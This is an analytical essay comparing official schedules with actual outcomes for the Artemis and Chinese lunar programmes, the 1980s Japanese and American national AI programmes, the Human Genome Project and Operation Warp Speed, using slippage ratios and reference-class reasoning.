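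GAO's estimate was closer than NASA's but still too optimistic. In November 2023 GAO judged a landing in 2025 unlikely. NASA was allowing 79 months to develop the lander, 13 fewer than the average for its major projects, even though most of those don't carry people. Using a simple form of reference class forecasting, GAO estimated that the landing would come in early 2027 if the lander took the average time. If the landing happens at the end of 2028, the ratio of actual to forecast time will be about 1.6 for GAO's estimate and about 2.4 for NASA's date at the time, December 2025.

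NASA's own analysts were also less optimistic than the agency was in public. In December 2023, they set a formal baseline of February 2028 for the lander, with a 70% chance of meeting it, according to SpaceNews. The next month, NASA announced a landing date of September 2026. The lander could therefore be 17 months late for the public date and still meet the baseline.

NASA had kept a much less likely date for the living quarters of a planned space station near the Moon, another part of Artemis. NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reports in *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) that the contract aimed for launch readiness in November 2024. Several schedule analyses had put the chance of that below 1%. Two years later, a review board found no chance of meeting the replacement date, October 2025, and warned that unrealistic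 schedules might be leading to worse engineering decisions.

In 2026 NASA stopped work on the living quarters, a more powerful upper stage for the SLS, an adapter for that stage and a second launch tower. The combined value of the four contracts had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The Inspector General's projected delivery dates implied slippage ratios ranging from 2.0 for the tower to 3.1 for the adapter. The delays came from the contractors' performance and from NASA's changes to its plans and requirements.

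### Where Artemis stood in December 2026

Artemis has flown twice, both times later than NASA had planned in 2019. An uncrewed test flight of Orion, planned for 2020, took place in November 2022. Artemis II, planned for 2022, flew in April 2026. It took four astronauts around the Moon in nearly ten days and, according to NASA's *Moon to Mars* (2022, since updated), farther from Earth than anyone had been before.

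In February 2026, before the second flight, NASA added the Earth-orbit test now called Artemis III. The crew will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. NASA also decided to keep the SLS in its present form and cut the planned gap between flights from three years to ten months, according to Payload's *NASA Pushes Crewed Moon Landing to Artemis IV*.

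In October officials said Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). The Artemis IV landing was still due by the end of 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that NASA had not chosen which company's lander to use and planned to wait for test results.

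NASA says its 2028 landing date has not changed since the middle of 2025. But according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026), the Inspector General found in a March 2026 audit of the landers that the deadline had been June 2027 until NASA recently changed it, and that SpaceX would have missed the June date. If the audit is right, NASA postponed the landing within the past ten months rather than keeping its date for more than a year.

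The landers and spacesuits may not be ready in 2028. The Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that both landers have had delays and technical problems, although their fixed-price contracts have kept cost growth to 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin. A later audit concluded that the spacesuits might not be ready until 2031, according to *NASA IG Raises More Questions About Readiness for Human Lunar Landings*.

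Past delays suggest a similar date. Even if NASA lands at the end of 2028, the four earlier Artemis schedules will have ratios between 1.6 and 1.8. Applying those ratios to the February 2026 schedule gives a landing date between late 2030 and spring 2031. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because the capsule and rocket have now carried a crew and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the landers and suits.

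### China's 2030 target

Chinese officials have said since 2023 that they will land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Their plan requires two launches of a new rocket, the Long March-10. One will carry a lander called Lanyue, and the other will carry three astronauts in a capsule called Mengzhou. The two spacecraft will dock in lunar orbit, and two of the astronauts will go down to the surface.

*China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Marcia Smith, 2026) describes the schedule that the programme's chief designer, Wang Xiang, presented at a Beijing symposium in October 2026. An uncrewed Mengzhou is due to fly in Earth orbit in 2027, and an uncrewed Lanyue is due to land on the Moon in 2028. Both are due to rehearse the whole mission in 2029, before the crewed landing in 2030.

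The deadline depends partly on translation. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) gives the target as "by 2030", while Fan and Li's *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026) is stricter. Taken literally, "before 2030" means by the end of 2029, so a landing in the year on Wang's schedule would be late.

In 2025 engineers tested the capsule's escape system on the launch pad and practised a landing and take-off with Lanyue on Earth. In February 2026 they flew a Long March-10 test rocket to low altitude and separated the capsule at the point of greatest aerodynamic pressure, according to Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026). A related rocket, the Long March-10B, reached orbit on its first flight in July. Few of these tests had a firm public date in advance, so they are better evidence that the programme is progressing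 than that it is keeping to its schedule.

In 2025 the space agency listed Mengzhou's first orbital mission for 2026, but Wang's schedule puts it in 2027. In late November 2026 the rocket and capsule had not yet begun joint exercises at the launch site. The landing date has not changed, so there is less time to fix any problems found in the test flights.

The schedule allows one major test a year. David (2026) reports in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* that one of Wang's planning rules is to try to fly each crewed mission without a crew first. If the 2028 landing test fails, engineers may have to repeat it before the rehearsal, and the crewed landing would probably slip beyond 2030.

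China's space station is the closest precedent for a Chinese Moon landing. The government approved the station in 2010 for completion around 2020 and finished it in late 2022, after a heavy rocket failed in 2017. That gives a slippage ratio of about 1.2, which would move the landing from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2032. This estimate is weak because it rests on one earlier programme. Still, neither it nor the estimate for Artemis supports much confidence in the official dates, and the two are too close, given their likely errors, to predict which country will land first.

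### Knowledge, money and changes of president

When Kennedy spoke in May 1961, one American had been to space, for 15 minutes. NASA hadn't decided how to reach the Moon and didn't know whether the surface would support a spacecraft. Planners of every later programme knew that a landing was possible and had rock samples and flight records from six successful landings.

The newer missions are harder than Apollo in some respects. NASA wants longer stays near the lunar south pole, and SpaceX's lander has to refuel in orbit, which Apollo's did not. Even so, Constellation ran out of money before its engineers met a problem they couldn't solve, and their better knowledge did not make up for having a smaller budget than Apollo.

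NASA received about 1% of federal spending in 1989, 0.7% in 2004 and 0.5% in 2019. Its budget grew fivefold in three years under Apollo, and none of the later promises was followed by a comparable increase. For fiscal year 2027, with the landing due in 2028, the White House proposed cutting NASA's funding by more than 20%, according to GAO. Congress may refuse, as it largely did the year before. In 2026 GAO was still asking NASA for a full cost estimate of Artemis III, which it had first recommended in December 2019, when that mission was to make the programme's first landing.

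Apollo also had a rival that seemed to be winning. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and Kennedy set his deadline to beat it. No country was racing the United States to the Moon in 1989 or 2004. China now is, and one of the aims of Artemis IV is to land before China does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artemis*. So far this competition has helped to change the plan and speed up the work, but it hasn't produced a budget like Apollo's.

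The later promises also had to survive changes of government. Apollo ran under three presidents, but Democrats held the White House until six months before the landing, and Johnson had helped to start the programme. Since 1989, the White House has changed parties four times with a lunar programme under way, and two of those changes led to the programme's end. The Space Exploration Initiative ended under Clinton, and Constellation ended under Obama. Artemis survived the changes in 2021 and 2025.

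If that rate held, a programme would have a 25% chance of surviving two such changes. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the 1989 initiative was nearly dead before Clinton took office. But a landing date 12 or more years away, like those set in 1989 and 2004, leaves time for more than one change of party, and neither programme had enough money to finish sooner.

Artemis had advantages that the 1989 initiative lacked. By 2021 NASA had built much of the first rocket and capsule, and it now says that every state has contributed to the programme. But Constellation also had large contracts when Obama proposed cancelling it, and Congress saved the capsule and much of the rocket work but not the 2020 landing. A forecaster who took that support as a sign that the landing would happen on time would have been wrong by at least eight years.

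## The national AI programmes of the 1980s in Japan and the United States

In the early 1980s the governments of Japan and the United States set ten-year schedules for building computers that could reason, see and understand speech, which nobody had yet done. Both programmes lasted about as long as planned and produced fast new hardware, but neither delivered the machines its sponsors had described at the start.

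### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its plan for a fifth generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Engineers distinguished the first four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. MITI wanted the fifth to store knowledge as facts and rules, draw conclusions from it, and communicate with people through speech, pictures and ordinary language. The plan set numerical targets for some aims, such as a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest.

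In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) and staffed it with researchers on loan from computer companies. Reports at the time put the planned public budget at about ¥100 billion, or $450 million, over ten years. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by a Japanese computing society, gives the actual cost as about ¥54 billion over 11 years. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) converts almost the same sum to $417 million. The two dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen by about 70%.

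Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, based the project on logic programming, in which a person writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Ken is Yumi's father and Yumi is Taro's mother, and the rule that a parent's father is a grandfather, it can conclude that Ken is Taro's grandfather. Conventional computers of the time could make 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and a billion. A computer can often check many rules independently of one another, so ICOT planned to reach that speed by connecting hundreds of processors to work in parallel.

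| Phase | Purpose | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Develop the basic methods | PSI, a single-processor machine for logic programs, and its operating system |
| 1985–88 | Build small parallel prototypes | Multi-PSI, with up to 64 processors, and KL1, a parallel logic language |
| 1989–92 | Build a complete prototype | Five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), the largest with 512 processors, and trial programs for legal reasoning, genetics and chip design |

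ICOT kept to this schedule except for one extra year of evaluation and improvements, so the ten-year project took 11 years, a slippage ratio of 1.1. By ICOT's own account, its fastest machines passed 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range.

But a PIM could not hold a conversation or identify what was in a photograph. ICOT did little work on speech, images or large-scale translation once the project was under way, and the project ended without meeting its aims in those areas.

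One reason was that faster inference did not supply the knowledge to reason with. Experts had to turn what they knew into rules, and the resulting systems failed on cases that the rules did not cover. Much of what people use to recognise a face or follow a conversation is hard to state as rules. Running programs in parallel also made programming harder. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries alternative solutions automatically. KL1 ran well on many processors but committed to one alternative at a time, so programmers had to write much of the search themselves.

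ICOT's specialised hardware also had to compete with ordinary microprocessors, which manufacturers sold in huge numbers and improved quickly. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a specialised machine that starts five times as fast loses its lead in less than five years. By 1992 companies could run logic programs on cheap workstations that also ran the rest of their software, so they had little reason to want a PIM. MITI gave ICOT's software away, and a two-year follow-up project moved it onto ordinary computers.

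The project had lasting benefits. It trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, according to The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992). In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven, a British adviser on industrial policy who had worked briefly at ICOT, credited the project with improving Japanese software and changing how Europe organised computing research. He thought the most valuable part was the planning, which brought experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. None of these benefits was a capability that MITI had set out to build by 1992.

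### The forecast of a Japanese lead

The best-known outside forecast proved too optimistic about Japan's chances. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could gain a commanding lead in computing unless the United States organised a national response. They wrote that losing the industry would be "a mortal economic wound" (quoted in *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?*, 2019). Feigenbaum told a congressional committee in June 1983 that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable".

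Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He had also co-founded two companies that sold the technology, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and both later won contracts under the American programme. He may have been sincere, but he had a commercial interest in the technology.

Other computer scientists were sceptical at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reviewed the book harshly in *The New York Review of Books* in October 1983. He argued that it greatly exaggerated what such machines would be able to do, and he was right about the following decade.

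Japan did not gain the lead either. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency originally commissioned, concludes that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the ten years. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning, like Kennedy's about the spread of nuclear weapons, was conditional, and the United States did respond. But the American response can't explain why ICOT's machines failed to understand speech or pictures. Even some supporters of the American programme thought Japan had already been heading in the wrong technical direction.

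The warning was more effective as a reason to launch a programme. Within two years of the Tokyo conference the United States had started a billion-dollar AI effort, and Britain soon followed with its Alvey programme. Fear of Japan was only one cause, since President Reagan was already increasing military research and American computer scientists were seeking money to develop faster chips and parallel machines.

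### How DARPA chose its dates

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund a broad range of research and follow whatever worked. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted military products with delivery dates, because he didn't think Congress would pay for anything vaguer.

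Kahn thought it was unrealistic to promise particular machines in advance. Under pressure from Cooper, he asked experts where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money, and built the schedule from their answers. Most of these experts belonged to the research community that DARPA already funded. Kahn agreed to supply the dates only if the plan named no authors. An earlier draft of the plan had said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are very hard to schedule.

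DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), published that October, estimated a cost of about $600 million for the first five years. It described three applications, one for each of the main armed services:

- an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, which would scout up to 50 km across country at speeds of up to 60 km/h;
- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, which would monitor an aircraft, help to plan its mission and understand spoken commands;
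- a battle management system for the Navy, which would interpret enemy movements, simulate possible responses and draft the operational plan.

DARPA's schedule ran to 1993. Computers were to recognise simple terrain by fiscal year 1986, match landmarks to maps by 1988 and carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992. Speech systems were to handle 1,000 words by 1988 and 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992. DARPA described the schedule as a flexible planning framework, but Cooper used it to promote the programme.

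Some milestones were deliberately harder than researchers thought reasonable. Clinton Kelly, who organised the three applications, asked computer vision specialists for targets for the land vehicle. He found their answers too conservative and "added twenty percent". The specialists objected, and Kelly accepted a compromise that they still thought too difficult.

### The autonomous land vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract for the vehicle in August 1984. It built an eight-wheeled machine nearly three metres wide, with a video camera and later a laser scanner to measure distances. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned.

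| Demonstration | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of fairly straight road | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or 3.5 km/h |
| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h, take a sharp bend, turn round and return | Passed |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

All of these succeeded on schedule. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle also drove itself across open country, avoiding gullies and bushes, along a route it had planned from a digital map.

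But the engineers were tuning the vehicle to one test track. Its vision system mistook shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud on the road for the road's edge. The first road-following program worked in the laboratory but sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement worked only on flat ground, a third could not handle bends, and a fourth ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

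The deadlines also kept better technology off the vehicle. Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure, so it mostly used existing equipment and narrow solutions. University researchers were supposed to try out new ideas on the vehicle but could seldom get access to it. Roland and Shiman conclude that the demonstrations held back the research Cooper had expected them to advance.

In November 1987, the day after the most successful demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project, and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. In April 1988 it cancelled the vehicle. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the Army had shown little interest. One officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be too easy a target. In the demonstrations, the vehicle reached only a third of the speed DARPA had described in 1983, and it did so on a prepared road instead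 of rough country.

### The pilot's associate and battle management

The Air Force wanted the pilot's associate and took over much of its direction. In February 1986 DARPA chose teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, which paid half the cost, hoping to win a later fighter contract. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes Lockheed's first demonstration, in March 1988. In a simulated flight, the system found a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evading an attack.

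The system needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. DARPA's timeline called for expert systems to run at five times real time by 1993, 30 times as fast as this system ran. The developers did not consider themselves late, because they hadn't used the fastest machines available and expected better ones by about 1990. After the demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years. A second demonstration succeeded in November 1989, but the project ended around 1991 without putting the associate into service.

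The battle management project came closest to meeting its goals. DARPA and the Navy planned five cooperating expert systems for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. In June 1986 they installed a prototype of the first, which tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do work in 90 minutes that took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely. Navy officers had tested each version and asked for changes, so the developers knew what the users needed.

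This first system did a small part of what DARPA had described. Work on the second began almost a year late, in August 1987, and the developers did not start the other three until 1988. A related system aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was useful enough for the Navy to take it on a six-month voyage, but it could not keep up with events. Its university developers also lacked security clearances, so they had to improve it without seeing the Navy's data.

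### Where the money went

In its early years, fiscal 1985 to 1988, the initiative had about $407 million available, three quarters of the $545 million implied by the 1983 plan. Congress cut military research, and a deficit-reduction law of 1985 forced further cuts. President Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, so the rest of the Pentagon took larger cuts. DARPA's leaders also moved money from the initiative to other projects, including anti-tank weapons.

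These cuts do not explain the programme's disappointing results well, although some insiders blamed them. Computer design became the programme's clearest success even though the budget for new designs fell by more than a third in 1986, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell by only 8%. The hardware cuts delayed some of the machines that AI researchers were waiting for, but even with more money, the researchers would not have known how to write a vision program that worked on every road.

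Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed. He compared pursuing it to trying to row to the Moon, where adding rowers would not help. By 1989 he had cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million, while protecting work on parallel computers.

A revised 1989 plan, which DARPA never released, treated machine intelligence as one kind of software instead of the goal of the whole programme. DARPA then moved much of the effort into a government-wide programme for high-performance computing. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing.

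### The claim that the research paid off later

Defenders of Strategic Computing judge it by what the research led to. Good Science Project points out that parts of the pilot's associate improved as planned and that later systems reused some of the work. Speech recognition is the best example. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon University system recognised 1,000 words with more than 90% accuracy, a year before the plan required it. DARPA also helped fund the Connection Machine, an early computer with thousands of processors, and estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped 100 students earn doctorates.

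The Strategic Computing Initiative's planning research led to a scheduling program called DART, which the military used to move supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. American officials later said that DART's savings had repaid thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI. If that is even roughly right, the research was a good investment, though DART was not one of the three applications promised in 1983.

The land vehicle's successors did eventually work. Carnegie Mellon had started building a smaller research vehicle under the programme, and a later version reached 100 km/h on a highway in the 1990s. It used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Strategic Computing had largely passed over this approach. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 212 km desert course in a DARPA competition, and the winner averaged about 30 km/h. The plan's end date was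 1993, so counting from 1983, this took 22 years instead of 10, a slippage ratio of about 2.2. That ratio is generous to the programme, because the vehicles followed a route set by satellite coordinates and did no scouting.

Japan's original aims took longer still. By about 2023, commercial AI systems could converse, translate and answer questions about pictures. That was about 42 years after MITI's 1981 plan, which had allowed ten, so the ratio of actual to planned time is about 4. ICOT was right that such machines were possible and would need many processors working in parallel, and these systems use thousands. But ICOT expected them to reason from rules that people had written, and they instead learned from enormous amounts of text and images. American companies did much of the work that produced them.

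### Setting a date before there is a method

DARPA's planners calculated what their machines would need. In one laboratory experiment, a small robot took 15 minutes of computing to move one metre down a corridor. To move at a walking pace of about one metre a second, it would need a computer 900 times as fast, and to move at 60 km/h, it would need one about 15,000 times as fast. The planners could then estimate when such computers would exist. Computing speed had risen steadily for decades, and they forecast it fairly well, as Kahn and Wiener had in 1967.

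The calculation assumed that software that worked in corridors would also work outdoors if it ran fast enough. It didn't, and no existing trend showed when someone would invent software that did. By December 1942, the scientists planning the first atomic bombs were in a better position because they had already run a chain reaction and knew roughly what the factories had to make.

A forecaster can estimate separately the chance that computers will be fast enough by the target date and the chance that anyone will have found a workable method by then. If these are, say, 90% and 20%, and independent, the chance of having both is 18%, although most items on the schedule may be on time. Speech recognition kept to its schedule better than vision partly because researchers already had methods that improved steadily with more computing and could measure their progress in words recognised.

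Both sponsors could also meet their deadlines by doing something easier than they had announced. ICOT finished its parallel machines in the planned decade without making them able to interpret images or speech, and Martin Marietta's vehicle passed tests on a road its engineers knew well. Judged by whether they met milestones on time, both programmes would have looked healthy in 1987. An outsider would have needed a test the developers had not prepared for, such as driving on an unfamiliar road, to judge whether the final date was realistic.

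## The Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, which beat expectations

In April 2003 the leaders of the Human Genome Project declared it complete, more than two years ahead of schedule. In December 2020, with help from a government programme called Operation Warp Speed, the United States authorised two Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. These two programmes are the strongest evidence against expecting every programme to be late. But they are famous partly because they succeeded, so they show that a programme can beat expectations, not how often that happens.

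### The genome plan and its price limit

The human genome contains about 3 billion pairs of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading them in order. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American part of the project. NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) put the cost at about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in total.

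Nobody could have sequenced the genome for that price in 1990. Experienced laboratories were paying $2 to $5 per base, which implied $6 billion to $15 billion for the whole genome. One person with one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 bases a day, so the genome's 3 billion bases would have taken about 4,100 years of machine time. The largest genome published by then was a virus's, with 170,000 bases.

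NIH and DOE therefore postponed most of the sequencing. Scientists would first map the chromosomes by locating landmarks along them, and look for cheaper sequencing methods. The agencies ruled out large sequencing projects until the cost fell below 50 cents per base, or $1.5 billion for the whole genome. They also set goals for 1995 that outsiders could check, such as a target spacing for the landmarks on each map and 10 million bases of human sequence.

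Collins and Galas (1993) reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that most of this work was on or ahead of schedule. Scientists finished the genetic map, which is based on how often people inherit landmarks together, in 1994, a year early. But the agencies postponed the most detailed physical map, which measures distances in bases, from 1995 to 1998. They also dropped a goal of training 600 people a year.

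Collins and Galas warned that the project could still miss its 2005 deadline, because laboratories might reach 50 cents per base by 1996 but would be sequencing too slowly. The 1993 budget was $171 million instead of the planned $219 million, and the two officials wanted $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. Because the goals were numerical, the managers could see this problem 12 years before the deadline.

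### Competition from Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence most of the genome in three years. The public project was sequencing long pieces of DNA whose positions it had already mapped. Celera planned to break the whole genome into fragments, sequence them and use computers to put them in order.

By autumn 1998, eight years after its official start, the public project had finished only about 6% of the sequence. At that year's capacity of about 90 million bases a year, the rest would have taken about 30 years. The agencies nevertheless moved the completion date from 2005 to the end of 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they promised the draft within a year.

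| Forecast made | Prediction | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | Complete sequence by the end of 2005 | Declared complete in April 2003 | 0.8 |
| October 1998 | Complete sequence by the end of 2003 | Declared complete in April 2003 | 0.9 |
| October 1998 | Draft by the end of 2001 | Announced in June 2000 | 0.5 |
| March 1999 | Draft within a year | Announced in June 2000 | 1.3 |

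The only miss in the table was by about three months, on the most ambitious schedule. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together at the White House. Celera had taken about two years instead of three, though it used the public project's data as well as its own.

Celera clearly affected the public schedule. Mark Guyer, an NIH genome official, said the early release of a draft "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement", according to Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA*. Lower costs also contributed. Pilot projects had cut the cost to between 20 and 30 cents per base by March 1999, according to *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, from the NIH's genome institute, NHGRI. Had costs not fallen, a rival could have embarrassed the project's leaders without making a faster schedule possible.

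### Why the genome schedule held

The basic sequencing method already worked in 1990, and the main difficulty was doing it cheaply on a huge scale. The managers of the 1980s AI programmes had set dates for machines that nobody knew how to program, whereas genome scientists could track the price per base and the number of bases finished each year.

The price limit kept laboratories from starting the expensive part too soon. Sequencing a third of the genome at $2 per base would have cost $2 billion, two thirds of the planned budget. Waiting made the project look far behind for most of its duration, so an outsider who judged it in 1998 by the share of bases finished would have been much too pessimistic.

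The work was also easy to divide, like building a solar farm and unlike building a nuclear reactor. Twenty centres in six countries took part, and a delay at one did not stop the others.

NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the American cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, 10% less than the $3 billion forecast. The annual budgets for 1988 to 2003 in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation. Neither total includes foreign spending, although a British centre expected to produce about a third of the draft.

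Only a small part of this money went to human sequencing. The agencies also paid for maps, new technology, research on other organisms and studies of ethics. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million, or about 15 cents per base overall.

### Complete in 2003 or in 2022

Whether the project finished early depends partly on which start date is used. A government advisory committee recommended a 15-year project in April 1987, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Timeline*, and Congress first funded the work for fiscal year 1988. Counted from that recommendation, the project took 16 years, a slippage ratio of 1.1.

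The definition of "complete" matters more, because the agencies' 1990 goals included the complete sequence of human DNA, and the version released in 2003 still had almost 400 gaps. That version covered 99% of the regions that contain genes, with fewer than one error per 10,000 bases. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive. Sequencing machines of the time read short pieces, and researchers could not work out where a short piece belonged if the same sequence occurred in hundreds of places.

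Scientists needed machines that could read much longer pieces, some more than 100,000 bases long. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, used two such technologies to fill in the remaining 8% for every chromosome except Y. A paper published in August 2023 reported the complete Y chromosome. The slippage ratio, measured from April 1990 to the 2022 sequence, is 2.0.

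The project's 1998 plan already allowed for gaps that nobody could close, provided that scientists recorded where they were, so its leaders had not lowered the standard at the last minute. The missing DNA also contained few protein-coding genes, the best-understood kind. Nurk and colleagues found 99 new genes that probably code for proteins, compared with almost 20,000 in the whole genome. The 2003 sequence gave most researchers what they had been promised, but a forecast that every base would be known by 2005 would have been wrong by 17 years.

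### Forecasts of a Covid vaccine

*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker et al., 2013) estimated that a new vaccine took an average of 10.7 years to go from laboratory work to market, and had a 6% chance of getting there. The best-known fast case was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but 40 years later none had been licensed.

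In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, said that a Covid vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, a co-inventor of a rotavirus vaccine, called this "ridiculously optimistic". At the end of April *The New York Times* estimated in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* that development at the usual pace would last into the 2030s. President Trump presented Operation Warp Speed on 15 May and hoped for a vaccine by the end of the year. NBC News reported that experts thought he would need a "miracle".

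Forecasters surveyed in 2020 were also too pessimistic. In late June, Kane and colleagues (2020) asked 28 vaccine specialists when the general public in the United States or Canada could get a vaccine, and reported the answers in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. The specialists' average best guess was September or October 2021, and their average for the earliest possible date was June 2021. In April, Good Judgment, a company that employs people with strong forecasting records, had asked its forecasters when enough doses for 25 million Americans would be distributed. They at first thought this unlikely before April 2021.

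The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauci, early March 2020 | A vaccine in 12–18 months | Authorised after 9 months | 0.5–0.8 |
| Good Judgment, April 2020 | Doses for 25 million people, probably after March 2021 | Early February 2021 | 0.8 or less |
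| Specialists, late June 2020 | Available to the public in September or October 2021 | Open to all American adults by 19 April 2021 | About 0.6 |
| Operation Warp Speed, June 2020 | 300 million doses by January 2021 | Late April 2021 | 1.4 |

Fauci was partly an insider, because his institute was developing Moderna's vaccine with the company. His forecast of 12–18 months also looks better if it is judged against full approval, which the FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, almost 18 months after he spoke.

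### The target of 300 million doses

In June 2020, Operation Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, according to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a fact sheet from the federal health department (HHS). Officials stressed that they could not guarantee a vaccine by then, FDAnews reported in *Administration Pledges 300 Million Vaccine Doses Through Operation Warp Speed*.

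By 12 January the government had made nearly 38 million doses available for states to order, 13% of the target, according to Rev's *Operation Warp Speed COVID-19 Press Conference Transcript by Defense Officials January 12* (2021). By the end of the month companies had released about 64 million, or 21%. The ratio of 1.4 in the table is based on a deadline of 31 January.

The department had changed the target by then. In the December version of *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, HHS still promised 300 million doses, but only "the initial doses" were due by January 2021. The programme met this easier target.

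Officials were too optimistic even when forecasting two weeks ahead. In mid-December they expected to distribute 20 million doses by the end of the month, according to PBS's *Operation Warp Speed officials give COVID-19 vaccine update*. They had distributed about 12 million by 30 December.

The original target relied heavily on vaccines that were not ready. In May the government agreed to buy 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, the first due as early as October. The company's American trial stopped in September after a volunteer fell ill. It resumed only on 23 October, and the FDA never authorised the vaccine. Pfizer also halved its worldwide production forecast for 2020, partly because of problems with raw materials.

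### How the vaccines arrived so quickly

A company normally tests a vaccine in stages and builds large-scale production only when it expects the product to sell, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion and paid for production while trials were still running, so the government would lose the money if a vaccine failed. Millions of doses were therefore ready when the FDA authorised the first vaccines, although the early production did not speed up the trials.

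Overlapping the trials brought the authorisations forward. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), some companies overlapped the phases of their trials and ran them alongside animal studies. Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July, each with at least 30,000 volunteers. Such a trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Infections surged in the United States that autumn, and both companies had results by mid-November.

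The programme also backed six candidates, two of each of three types, much as the atomic bomb project paid for several ways of making fissile material. Only the two that used messenger RNA (mRNA) met the end-of-year date. The FDA authorised a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022, and never authorised the other two. A programme that chose one of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of a vaccine in 2020.

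Much of the speed came from research that began long before the programme. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Researchers had spent decades making mRNA stable and safe enough to inject. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, caused by related coronaviruses, they also identified the best protein to target and learned how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna and the NIH settled their design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

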